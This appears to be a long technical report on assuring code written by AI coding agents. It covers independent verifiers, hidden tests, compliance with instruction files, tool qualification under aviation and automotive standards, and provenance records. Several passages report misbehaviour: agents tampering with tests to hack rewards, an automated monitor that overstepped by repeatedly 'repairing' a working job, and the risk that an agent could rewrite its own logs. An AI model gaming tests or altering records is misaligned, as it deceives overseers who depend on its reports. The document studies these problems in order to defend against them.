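The model from another provider did no better than the builder's own tests. It did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The comparison covers only one pair of models and can't separate a difference in skill from a difference in blind spots. Still, the result fits the formula, in which a checker's weakness can outweigh the benefit of its independence. A team that changes model families should therefore measure how many planted faults the new verifier catches.

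The equipment service is a small example of complete correlation. The builder and all the same-model verifiers caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, and the other provider's model never caught the remaining one either. If two of these checks were independent and each missed one fault in 15, both would miss the same fault about once in 225, but here both missed one in 15.

Separate verifiers also raise false alarms. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of their tests rejected correct behavior, usually on a point the specification left open. These rates are low, but in a rerun of the best verifier's tests, a rule that stopped any release with a failed test would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Somebody has to review the failures, which brings back some of the human work the tests were meant to save.

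### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can also read code without writing tests. Zhao and colleagues summarize two benchmarks of whether such reviewers notice cheating. In EvilGenie, where agents can tamper with their tests, AI judges detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did. TRACE contains 517 records of agents at work, covering 54 kinds of hack, and GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks. Newer models may do better, but a model isn't a neutral judge of its own work. Sion and April cite studies in which models favored their own text and struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

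These benchmarks compare AI reviewers with tests or with a known answer, so they don't show how AI reviewers compare with people or static analysis. The three miss different flaws. A person may know that the shop runs four servers, while an AI reviewer has that information only if it is written down where the reviewer can find it. A static analysis tool applies fixed rules, so misleading comments don't affect its results, and it wasn't trained on the same text as the agent. Its misses should therefore be less correlated with the agent's, but only for the kinds of flaw that its rules describe, and no standard rule covers where a rate limiter should keep its count.

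### Hidden tests, fuzzing and formal proof

The simplest protection is to keep the tests that decide a release where the agent can't edit them. This stops the agent from deleting or weakening a test, but the agent can still fit the code to tests it can read, so the team also has to hide them. Sion and April's verifier hides the test code from the builder and gives it only an example of each failure, with the input, what happened and which promise was broken.

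Giving the agent more visible tests instead has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but rose by 25 points for the compiler task.

Hidden tests cover only the inputs that their author thought of, and they can also be wrong. In a pilot by Sion and April, the builder failed one of 20 tasks, and that failure occurred because the hidden tests required behavior that was not in the specification. Teams can use mutation testing to check whether tests are sensitive enough. A tool plants small faults in the program and counts how many the tests catch. A good score doesn't show that the tests' expected results are right.

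Fuzzing, another of the SSDF's examples, feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs, which depend less on what the agent expected users to do. But a fuzzer detects only failures such as crashes or violations of a stated rule. It could send millions of strange requests to one server without revealing that the shop's four servers count separately.

Formal proof is stronger because it can show that a program meets a precise specification for every permitted input. A separate program can check each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether the agent that wrote the code also wrote the proof. A checked proof therefore removes most of the need for an independent checker to confirm that the code matches its specification. The SSDF draft adds an example under PW.5.1 that recommends formal methods and provers where appropriate, especially for high-risk code.

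A proof about the code doesn't show that the specification is right. Sion and April separate what the stakeholders need (*R*), the written specification (*S*), the assumptions about where the software will run (*W*) and the program (*P*). Correct development needs *P* to satisfy *S*, and *S* and *W* together to guarantee *R*. The proof shows only that *P* satisfies *S*. For example, an agent could prove that the rate limiter never lets a customer send more than 100 requests a minute to one server. The proof would be valid, but a customer could still send 400 requests a minute across four servers.

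Aviation has the same limit despite its stricter rules. The FAA report warns that following DO-178C may only produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. It adds that DO-178C alone would not serve communities where developers write their own requirements. A team that lets its agent turn a one-line request into a specification is in the same position.

### A contract that a person approves

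Sion and April's answer is to have a person approve a "Verification Contract" before any code exists. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees, which are claims that a test could disprove, and the evidence needed for each one. For the rate limiter it might contain:

- **Requirement:** One customer's programs must not slow the service for others.
- **Guarantee:** The service accepts at most 100 requests a minute from one customer across all servers.
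- **Evidence:** A load test on four servers passes, and it fails when someone deliberately splits the count.
- **Open question:** Does a company with several accounts count as one customer?

The verifier writes its first tests from the contract and the specification, before it can read the code. Afterward it reports which guarantees it verified, which failed and which it could not test, and a person decides whether to release. In Sion and April's illustration, the report lists repeated payment requests across several servers as not verified, because the test environment couldn't reproduce them. With a similar entry for the rate limiter, the shop would have known what its evidence didn't cover.

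The length of the contract depends on the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person has a better chance of reading it properly. But the experiment didn't test this part of the proposal, because its verifiers worked directly from specifications and produced no contracts or reports.

The experiment offers some evidence on whether verifiers can find gaps in a specification. Verifiers working from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs, including questions about several ambiguities that Sion and April had planted. None asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, although the paper's sample contract lists that question, so the person who approves a contract still has to notice what it leaves out.

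### A healthcare platform that agents wrote and checked

Ferris and Bonilla studied one person who relied on many of these checks together. She had no formal training in software engineering but used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and note-taking support. They interviewed her twice in 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

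One agent wrote the code. A second, in a separate session, reviewed each change, and others audited wider parts of the system. For difficult decisions, the operator could ask models from several providers the same question, without showing them each other's answers. She then tried each change on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. She said she didn't trust a test "just because it passes," and she also checked the tests by recreating known failures.

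Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks with established security guidance that nobody had consulted when building them, and found checks for 69 of the 84 items (82.1%). This figure measures how many topics the checks addressed, not whether the platform was secure. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code were all Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots.

Many of the failures were in the checks themselves. Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting an error. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so checks that never ran didn't affect the score. Sion and April had a similar problem with their own test runner, which recorded tests it couldn't run as failures. They found out only because a builder rejected the resulting complaints.

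The operator could judge a scheduling page by using it, but she relied on software reports for backups and audits, and those reports were falsely reassuring. This is one project without a comparison group, and the operator had helped design the process she was describing, so it can't show how often such failures occur or whether the checks reduced defects overall.

The most serious incident occurred when a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed. It had permission to make repairs, so it repeatedly tried to fix the working job and disrupted the platform. Ferris and Bonilla recommend limiting what a check can do on its own, so that a wrong result doesn't immediately cause harm. The operator already applied this rule to the coding agents, which could not reach production data or release a change without her approval.

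## Training and competence rules applied to an agent

Training should keep people from writing the flaws that tests and reviews look for. If the rate limiter failed, the online shop might spend an hour explaining to its engineers why the count belongs in one shared place. They would probably remember this the next time they built something similar, and a manager could fairly criticize anyone who ignored it. A coding agent could make the same mistake that afternoon unless someone put the lesson into its next session, because it doesn't carry lessons over by itself.

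### The SSDF tasks that rely on learning

Under task PO.2.1, an organization defines roles and responsibilities in software development and reviews the roles periodically. In an optional example, Booth and colleagues suggest telling people about changes to their roles and confirming that they "understand the changes and agree to follow them". A person who agrees takes on a duty that the organization can hold them to later. An agent can also generate a statement of agreement, but that statement does not bind it in the next session.

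Task PO.2.2 calls for role-based training and periodic proficiency reviews. The training only helps if engineers still remember it months later. The reviews measure how well someone does a job and don't depend on memory, so a company could measure an agent in the same way.

PW.5.1, the task on secure coding practices, mostly concerns the code itself. Its examples include validating all inputs, avoiding unsafe functions and handling errors gracefully. A reader or a tool can check for these no matter who wrote the code. Another example is to use development environments with "just-in-time training-in-place", such as an editor that warns about an unsafe function as the developer types it. This suits an agent better than an annual course, because the warning arrives while the agent can still act on it.

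Under RV.3, the organization finds the root cause of each past vulnerability, looks for patterns, searches its software for similar flaws and changes its process if necessary. One example is to record the lessons "in a wiki that developers can access and search", which only works if developers remember the lesson or think to look it up. Another is to add automatic detection of the same root cause to the organization's tools, which catches the mistake no matter who wrote the code.

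### Whether an agent is staff, a tool or a supplier

The SSDF doesn't say what a coding agent is, and the answer affects which tasks apply to it.

| If the agent is | Main SSDF tasks | What the shop would do | Risk they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of staff | PO.2.1, PO.2.2 | Give it a role, train it and review its proficiency | The vendor can replace the model between reviews |
| A tool | PO.3.1, PO.3.2, PO.3.3 | Select it, assess its security, monitor its logs and have it generate records | A secure, genuine tool can still write insecure code |
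| An outside supplier | PO.1.3, PW.4.1, PW.4.4 | Give the vendor security requirements and check what it delivers | The vendor has never seen the code that the agent writes for the shop |

Treating the agent as staff subjects it to proficiency reviews, which are useful, but their schedule was designed for people, whose abilities rarely change overnight. Bad habits also vary from engineer to engineer, while many sessions of one model may share the same ones.

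An agent most naturally counts as a "tool." The examples under PO.3.2 include assessing each tool's security, verifying its integrity and monitoring its logs for policy violations and anomalous behavior. These steps mainly protect against tools that are out of date or have been tampered with. If you know that your version of a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, is genuine, you also know a lot about what it will do. But a genuine copy of a coding agent can write a safe rate limiter one day and an unsafe one the next.

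The wording of the supplier tasks fits an agent least well. PO.1.3 covers third parties that provide commercial software components for reuse, but an agent's vendor provides a service that writes new code on request. The vendor could promise that it built the agent securely, but it could hardly promise anything about a rate limiter it has never seen. PW.4.4 includes checking components for publicly known vulnerabilities, but public databases don't cover code that an agent has just written. The task also suggests reviewing, analyzing and testing what outsiders deliver, which is sensible for an agent's code too.

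The shop can treat the vendor as a supplier, the agent as a tool and the requester as the member of staff who needs training, all at the same time. But that training would have to change. A company could satisfy the wording of PO.2.2 by teaching all its engineers to write secure code, even if agents now write most of the code and the engineers have never learned to direct or check them.

### Instruction files as a substitute for training

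Developers usually give an agent standing guidance in an instruction file, a text file in the repository with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The coding tool loads it at the start of each session. After the rate limiter's failure, the shop could add a line such as "Keep request counts in the shared store, never in one server's memory." Every later session would then start with that guidance, and the file's history would show when the shop added it.

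Few teams use these files mainly for security. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that security guidance made up about 4.4% of the categorized content in instruction files for the Cursor editor.

Teams also tend not to revise these files after writing them. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories. About 58% had only one commit, partly because many were new, and 10.1% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. After allowing for age, Madatha found 0.4 commits a month for these files and 0.6 for the automated workflows in the same repositories. A team that copies another project's file and never revises it gives its agent something like a training course that doesn't cover the team's own past mistakes.

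### How reliably agents follow written rules

Having a rule in the file doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of instruction files from public projects, wrote scripts to check individual rules, and ran the scripts on commits agents made while those rules were in force. They could check 2,053 rules. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few rules were near that average, since agents always followed 54.4% of the rules and never followed 37.3%.

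The typical rule applied to only three commits, so many of these perfect or zero scores rest on little evidence. The split remained, though, when Voria and colleagues kept only rules with at least five relevant commits. Errors in the scripts are a larger problem, since only 71.3% of the 94 scripts checked manually tested their rule correctly. Some were too strict and others too lenient, so the average is approximate.

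The evidence on security rules is even more limited. The files contained 118 explicit security rules that described a concrete action, but the researchers could test only 18 of them against real commits. Agents followed those 18 at an average rate of 58.6%, close to the overall figure. Following many of the rules leaves no trace in the code. For example, if a file says to run a code-checking tool before every commit, the commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran it.

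In a controlled experiment, whether coding agents followed a written rule depended heavily on the model and the wording. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks that required agents to put a marker comment in every Python function they added or changed. The researchers worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

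| Model | Direct instruction | Instruction with a reason | "If you…" | "Never… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in the same harness, so if a team switched from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 without changing its file, compliance with the "never" version could fall from 70.7% to 17.3%. The last two models ran in a different harness, which may explain some of their low scores. An agent might also follow a security rule more often than one about a marker comment, and newer models may do better.

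The wording matters for security because many security rules are prohibitions. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) found 870 security rules in public CLAUDE.md files. The first rule word in about 45% of them was "never" or "do not".

Agents are even less likely to follow a rule in a file that their tools don't load automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies about AI contributions. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. They sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person. Agents would probably read security lessons in a wiki no more often than those policy files unless the shop copied the lessons into the instruction file.

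### Rules that software can enforce

Developers can enforce some rules without relying on the model to follow them. Claude Code has permission settings that block an action before the agent can take it. A developer can enforce "never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases a package to the public. No such setting can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to judge what counts as a secret.

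Yan estimated what share of the written security rules had a matching built-in control. The estimate was 4.4% under a strict definition, which required the control to cover the whole rule, and 16.6% under the loosest one. Teams may enforce some of the remaining rules with their own scripts, which Yan did not count. But the instruction file looks the same either way, so a developer who writes "never" can't tell from it whether anything will enforce the rule.

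Turning an agent's rules into separate checks improves compliance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes ContextCov, a system that converts the rules in an instruction file into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the agent had the same rules only in its prompt.

The shop's best record of the rate limiter's failure would therefore be an automatic test on four servers. The RV.3 example on automatic detection recommends this approach, which works equally well for an engineer who has forgotten the lesson. The line in the instruction file is still worth having because it may keep the agent from failing the test.

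Existing code in the repository also works as a kind of instruction. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote more secure code when nearby code already dealt with the relevant vulnerability, even without being told to follow it. Asking them to follow existing conventions strengthened the influence of the nearby code. This gives a company a new reason to carry out task RV.3.3, which is to search for flaws similar to one it has found, because removing those flaws leaves agents fewer bad examples to copy.

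### Evaluation before use and after a change of model

A company can test an agent, much as it can test a job applicant, by giving it typical tasks that contain known security traps. The SSDF supports this whether the agent counts as staff or as a tool, since PO.2.2 includes proficiency reviews and the examples under PO.3.2 include evaluating tools.

One good result proves little, because an agent's output varies. If an agent follows a rule in all of *n* independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is:

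1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

After 30 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11.6%. The company would need 368 clean runs to bring that upper limit below 1%. No employer could give an applicant 368 exams, but the main obstacle to testing an agent that many times is the computing cost. The result applies only to the kinds of task in the test.

The evaluation also covers only the model tested. The gap between the two Claude models suggests that a company should repeat the evaluation whenever the model changes, and probably when the harness or the instruction file does. PO.2.2 calls only for periodic reviews, so a new model could be in use for months before the next one. PW.6.1 has a better approach for compilers and build tools. Its examples recommend formal change management for updates and an audit of any unexpected change. A company could apply the same rule to its agents, although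 PW.6.1 doesn't mention them.

The company also has to know when the model changes, which is harder when the vendor chooses the model, as GitHub does for Copilot's code reviewer. Treating the vendor as a supplier helps, because a contract can require advance notice of model changes or let the customer stay on a fixed version for a time.

### Vulnerabilities in agent-written and human-written code

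If agents wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities than trained engineers do, the lack of training would hardly matter. Recent measurements don't settle this.

The figures least favorable to agents come from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on contributions from agents and people. Agents' code had 1.14 times as many security findings per line as people's, and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones. The outside libraries that agents added or updated had known vulnerabilities at 1.10 times the rate of those that people added or updated.

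Not every finding is a real vulnerability, however. The same study looked at how soon developers had to repair the code. Bug fixes came at about 1.5 times the rate for human code. The estimate for security fixes was 1.2 times, but the confidence interval was 0.82 to 1.75, so the true rate could be higher or lower than that for human code.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted pull requests instead of lines and found no class of weakness that was significantly more common in agents' work overall. Hardcoded credentials (passwords or keys written directly into the code) appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. The agents' share varied widely between products, at 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for both Codex and Cursor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to introduce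 bugs of any kind.

The studies use different units and scanners, and people may give agents easier or harder tasks than they keep for themselves, so the results don't support a general claim that agents write more or less secure code than people do. The differences between products are a stronger reason for a company to evaluate the agent it uses.

Even if the number of vulnerabilities per line stayed the same, the 2.8-fold rise in code output that Bodkin and colleagues measured would leave reviewers and tests with 2.8 times as many to find.

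### Tool qualification in aviation, cars and industry

Safety standards have a formal procedure for deciding how far to trust a tool. In aviation, DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion standard, DO-330, describes the qualification work at five levels. The strictest level applies to tools that could insert an error into the most critical flight software, and the lightest applies to many tools that could only fail to detect one.

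Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a tool gets a confidence level from 1 to 3 based on whether a fault in it could introduce or miss an error, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, puts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the running program. T2 tools check the program and could miss an error. T3 tools, such as compilers, generate something that ends up in the program. A coding agent fits T3 best, and the developer needs evidence that tools in this class behave as specified.

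To qualify a tool, engineers write down what it should do and show by testing that it does it. The results apply to later projects because the tool will behave the same way again. DO-178C's predecessor required this repeatability by allowing qualification only for deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

A coding agent can write different code each time it gets the same request. A company could reduce this variation by fixing the model version and turning off random sampling, but the agent might still be hard to predict. A slightly reworded request might lead to a different design, so testing the agent on a thousand requests would do little to predict how it handles the next one. Nobody could write a full specification for the agent either, because its job is to handle requests that nobody has thought of yet.

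Older code generators don't have this problem. MISRA (2025), a consortium that publishes coding guidelines for critical systems, defines automatic code generation as translating a model of a control system into source code, and compares it to compiling. Because the model is precise enough to run, ISO 26262 can require back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same test cases on the model and the generated code and compare the results. A request in English can't be run, so there is usually nothing to compare an agent's code with unless the agent is translating an existing program, as in the Bun port.

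### How MISRA C:2025 treats AI-generated code

MISRA's guidelines for the C programming language relax some rules for automatically generated code. DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* reports that the 2025 edition treats AI-generated code as handwritten and advises against using the relaxed categories for it. Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, attributes this to the lack of deterministic guarantees. Both accounts come from Parasoft, which sells tools for checking MISRA compliance but also has a member in the group that writes the guidelines.

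An agent's change that merges unread is safer to treat as handwritten, even though it fits one common description of generated code. In eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, a director at another tool company describes generated code as "never read or modified by a human". A rule against names that confuse the letter l with the number 1 serves no purpose for such code. But an engineer may have to read the agent's change after a failure, and the fact that nobody read it before merging doesn't make the agent reliable.

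Agents can follow many of these rules if they are given them. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 tasks in C++, a language related to C, using condensed versions of the rules. Finding the remaining violations still required a static analysis tool.

Following MISRA C isn't enough for certification on its own. *MISRA* (Banks, 2025), a set of training slides by the chair of the C working group, lists "MISRA C is all that is needed" as a common myth. The guidelines belong inside a development process that meets a standard such as ISO 26262 or DO-178C, and an assessor looks at the whole process.

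### Checking the output instead of the tool

The main reply to worries about qualification is that a company can verify the code instead of qualifying the agent. DO-178C requires qualification only when nobody verifies the tool's output, and ISO 26262 gives its lowest tool confidence level to tools whose errors the process is very likely to catch. MISRA's position is similar, because what wrote the code matters less if AI-generated code has to meet every rule for handwritten code. By the same reasoning, a company could rely on the SSDF's review and testing tasks instead of working out how to train an agent under PO.2.2.

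This works well for anything a check can establish with near certainty, such as whether the code calls an unsafe function. But most checks miss some flaws, so the number that reach customers still depends on how many the author put in. Suppose a team's checks miss 20% of vulnerabilities. If the team produces 2.8 times as much code with the same number of vulnerabilities per line, its checks must miss no more than about 7% to keep customers as safe as before. If the code also has 1.5 times as many vulnerabilities per line, the figure falls below 5%. The second case is pessimistic because it applies the ratio for high-severity scanner findings to all vulnerabilities.

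The reply also holds only if the verification doesn't rely on an unqualified tool. If a second agent reviews the code or writes the tests, and the team drops other checks because of it, the team is relying on a tool that could fail to detect an error. DO-330 and IEC 61508 cover such tools too, so the team has to decide whether the agent that checks the code needs qualification, rather than the agent that writes it.

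## Provenance records for agent-written code

A company that evaluates its agents can act on the results only if it knows which agent worked on which change. Suppose the online shop discovers that one model version tends to write code that keeps shared data in a single server's memory. To find other services with the same mistake, it needs a list of the commits that this version helped write. The records that normally accompany software don't cover the agent's work, because they trace the software only from the repository to the customer.

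### What build provenance still proves

SLSA's blog compares build provenance to a receipt that shows who or what built a piece of software, how, and from which inputs. For the release that contains the rate limiter, the record would identify the build platform, the repository, the commit and the finished package. A customer checks the platform's signature, confirms that the package matches the hash in the record, and compares the platform and repository with the ones the shop normally uses. None of these steps depends on who wrote the code, so they work equally well if an agent did.

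Provenance also makes other checks more useful. If a security firm examines the ordering service's source code, customers need some assurance that their copy was built from that code. SLSA is meant to let people assume that analysis and review of the source still apply to the package they receive.

Customers should compare the record with the expected platform and repository, because an attacker can build a malicious package from their own repository and still get a genuine record. SLSA (2026) points out that customers who require a particular builder can detect packages from an unusual pipeline, which they might miss if they only checked for a valid attestation. The advice followed an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in which the attacker exploited a lack of protections that Build Level 3 requires. One of these is to keep each build's cache separate, so that one build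 can't leave malicious files for the next.

Even a correct provenance record may be incomplete. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* notes that SLSA treats completeness as best effort even at Build Level 3, because a platform can't list an input it didn't detect. A SLSA level also covers only the package itself, not the libraries inside it.

### What a software bill of materials leaves out

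A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists those libraries. If the one that counts requests turns out to have a vulnerability, the shop can search its SBOMs for every release that contains it. But Kainan and Hershman point out that SBOMs don't show which agent session added the library or whether a person reviewed the choice. The entry is the same whether an engineer compared five libraries or an agent took the first one that worked.

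Some SBOMs can also list AI models, which makes sense for a product that runs a model, such as a chatbot. But the model that wrote the ordering service's rate limiter is a tool used to build the service, not part of it. Kainan and Hershman object that listing the model as a component still describes what the product contains, not how it was made.

### Whether agents check the packages they install

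Signatures, provenance and SBOMs protect a customer only if somebody checks them. When an agent picks the library, it acts as the customer. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) measured how often coding assistants look at these records before installing software.

Shan took six open-source research projects and made nine copies of each. One copy had no added records. Five had an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. Two had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, as a forged release might, and one had project information that contradicted itself. Shan then gave the copies to three models and asked them to install the software. Shan registered the plan in advance and scored the 1,920 trials from logs of what each model did, because a model's own explanation of why it acted can be unreliable.

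In 9 trials (0.5%), all involving Claude Sonnet 5, the assistant opened one of the records before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so none could have discovered the wrong issuers. Making the assistant ask for approval before each command didn't help, but a script granted every request, so the study doesn't show what a careful person would have done.

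More capable models did no better in a smaller follow-up. Claude Fable 5 opened no records in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 opened none in 72, and Kimi K2.6 opened one in 72.

The study has no human comparison group, and many engineers also install packages without checking a signature. The assistants were asked only to install the software, and they worked offline from a local copy, whereas an agent usually downloads packages from a public registry. The assistants may also have had little reason to expect provenance records. In an earlier sample of 30 research projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with an SBOM.

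Agents can also ask for packages that don't exist, because models sometimes invent plausible names. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an agent to install the package. Shan cites work by Spracklen and colleagues that established the problem, but that work measured older models, so its rates are a poor guide to how often current agents do this. An invented name normally causes an error that the agent can correct, so the danger is a name that someone has already registered. Build provenance offers limited protection, because the attacker's package can have a valid record. SLSA lists package selection among the threats it does not directly address.

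Agents can also miss known vulnerabilities. Shan, Bagmar and Saraf tested seven models in four harnesses and found that none of the combinations detected a vulnerable version at installation.

Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the verification. A company can do this in its package installer, which can block any package that a trusted platform didn't build, or in a private registry that offers only approved packages. Either would work for engineers as well as agents.

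### Labels on commits, lines and projects

Records of how an agent wrote the code have to start before build provenance does. The simplest is a line in the commit message, such as "Assisted-by: Claude Code (Opus 4.6)". The Linux kernel and Fedora projects use labels of this kind, according to Attested Delivery's *AI Provenance via git-creep Trailers Injected into SLSA externalParameters* (2026), a design document for software pipelines. Unlike "Co-authored-by", the wording shows that a tool was used without naming it as an author. The label has no session ID or cryptographic proof, so the shop could use it to find commits that Claude helped with but not to learn what happened in them.

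Attested Delivery prefers git-creep, a scheme with 18 labels that cover the tool, the session and how the AI took part. It also assigns each commit a confidence weight, which is 1.00 if the AI tool reported the commit, 0.50 if the developer declared pasting code from a chatbot, and 0.25 if the software detected the pasting. A script adds the labels whenever someone commits, and if it fails, the commit goes ahead without them. This saves developers from delays, but an unlabeled commit might be the work of a person or of an agent on a machine without the script.

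A session ID makes even a plain label much more useful. The blog post *Co-authored-by is a lie* describes putting the same ID in the commit and in the ticket for the task, so an investigator can trace a complaint about slow orders to the session that produced the code. The tool gitvow adds a step number and attaches a redacted note with the agent's stated plan, the tools it used and the files it touched.

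Anyone who writes the commit message can falsify these labels, as the malware that signed itself "claude" showed. Attested Delivery proposes copying them into the SLSA build record before the build platform signs it. Its companion guide, *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, explains that the signature then ties the record to a particular build workflow, an identity that nobody can forge by editing a commit message. But the signature shows only that the labels had those values at build time. If an engineer deleted the labels from the rate limiter's commit beforehand, the platform would sign a record with no indication of AI use.

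Other formats, such as Agent Trace, record the authorship of individual lines in a repository. Version 0.1.0 of Agent Trace was published as a request for comments in January 2026. Git AI and agentdiff also track which lines came from AI, and agentdiff signs its record when the code is written, so nobody has to estimate the AI-written share afterward. An auditor could use such a record to confirm that an agent wrote the line that keeps the count in memory, even if an engineer wrote the rest of the file.

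Line-level provenance records become harder to interpret as people edit the code. An engineer who changes one number in an agent's line may have made the only decision that matters. The tool that collects the data runs on the developer's machine, so a developer who controls the machine can turn the tool off or give it false information.

At the other extreme, a project can make one statement about all its code. Security Insights is a file format in which open-source projects describe their own security practices, such as how to report a vulnerability. A formal proposal would add fields for whether the project uses agents for none, some or most of its work, which agents it uses, and what policy governs them. The proposal began as a question about whether agent use was within the format's scope.

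Such a file takes almost no effort to maintain and could help a company decide which projects to examine more closely. But "some" could describe a project where an agent wrote one test or one where it wrote nearly everything. The maintainers write the file themselves and may not know which tools their contributors used, so even an honest answer could be wrong.

### Signed records of the agent's work

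Kainan and Hershman's proposal, Agentic Process Evidence, collects far more. Software connected to the agent's harness saves a log of each session, including prompts, tool calls, results and whatever reasoning the harness can capture. When the work produces a commit, the software signs a statement that identifies the commit and every session that contributed to it. Like SLSA, the statement uses in-toto, a framework for signed statements about steps in making software, so existing tools can check the signature.

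The agent must not have access to the log store or the signing key. Otherwise an agent that broke a rule could rewrite the log, and the system would sign the false version. A gate at merge or deployment retrieves the record, checks it against the company's policies and blocks the change if the record is missing. GitHub counts a skipped or neutral result as passing a required check, so the gate there has to report a failure when it finds no record.

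OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, organizes the work as well as recording it. According to the TODO Group, a network of corporate open-source offices, OpenFab turns a written request into a specification with machine-checkable criteria. It then writes the code, runs the checks and, if they pass, signs a record of how it made the change. The record, called an AI-BOM, can travel with the repository, so a customer can still verify it if the repository moves off GitHub. OpenFab can also require a set number of people to approve a change, and it stores their approvals as evidence.

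OpenFab can misread a request and carry the mistake into both the code and the criteria for checking it, just as an agent that writes its own tests can. The signed record would then correctly show that every check passed. Human approvers could catch the mistake if they read the specification.

| Record | What it captures | Who writes it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted-by label | The AI tool used for a commit | The developer or agent | Anyone who writes the commit message |
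| Agent Trace, Git AI | Which lines AI wrote | A tool in the coding environment | Anyone who controls that environment |
| Proposed Security Insights fields | A project's general use of agents | The maintainers | The maintainers |
| Agentic Process Evidence | The sessions behind a commit | Software attached to the harness | Whoever controls that software or its key |
| OpenFab AI-BOM | How a change was made, checked and approved | OpenFab | Whoever runs OpenFab and holds its keys |

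### A process record for the rate limiter

Applied to the online shop, with the requester in place of the sample's developer, Kainan and Hershman's sample record would look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The commit's hash | The record belongs to this exact commit |
| Harness | Cursor 3.5.33 | The harness reported this version |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8, with the dated version that ran | The harness reported this model |
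| Session logs | An address and a hash for each of three logs | Nobody has altered these logs since signing |
| Context | Hashes of the development and architecture guidelines | The sessions received these versions of the guidelines |
| Owner | The requester | This person is accountable for the commit |
| Reviewers | The requester | The requester oversaw the agent's work |
| Result | Completed | The commit was ready for review |
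| Signature | Made with the recording software's key | Nobody has altered the record since signing |

The auditor starts from the faulty release, uses build provenance to find the commit, and follows the commit to this record. The auditor then downloads the three logs, checks that their hashes match, and searches them for the point where the agent chose the counting library. If the agent compared a shared count with separate ones, the logs may contain its stated reasons. If the word "server" never appears in them, the auditor has good evidence that the agent never explicitly considered the question. In either case, the auditor learns more than the commit alone could show.

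The shop can also search the stored logs in the other direction. If the counting library, the harness or the model version turns out to be compromised, the logs show which sessions used it and which commits those sessions produced. The shop needed this list when it discovered a model's bad habit. The format requires the harness's name and version but makes the model optional, so a company that wants to search by model has to make that field compulsory.

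The "reviewers" field records who oversaw the agent, so in the sample the same developer is listed as both owner and reviewer. The colleague who approves the pull request isn't listed, because the software signs the record before that review. A customer who saw a name under "reviewers" could reasonably but wrongly assume that a second person had checked the code.

The second agent's review gets a separate record of its log, model and verdict. Comparing this record with the one for the change would show whether the same model wrote and reviewed the code, which affects how much assurance the approval provides.

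Developers often combine or rewrite commits before they reach the main branch, which changes the hashes. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend recording the commit that arrives on the main branch. But a gate that controls merging needs a record before that commit exists, so the company would have to issue a second record after the merge or prohibit rewriting.

### What a signature leaves open

Like a commit signature, the signature on a process record shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed. As Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, it doesn't show that the record is true or complete. Their sample record contains two contradictions, apparently by accident. The session takes place in April 2026, but the name of the model version ends in 20260701, which looks like a date in July. The log also records the agent adding rate limiting to a new file, but the hash listed for that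 file is the hash of an empty file. The sample only illustrates the format, but a real record with the same contradictions would pass a signature check.

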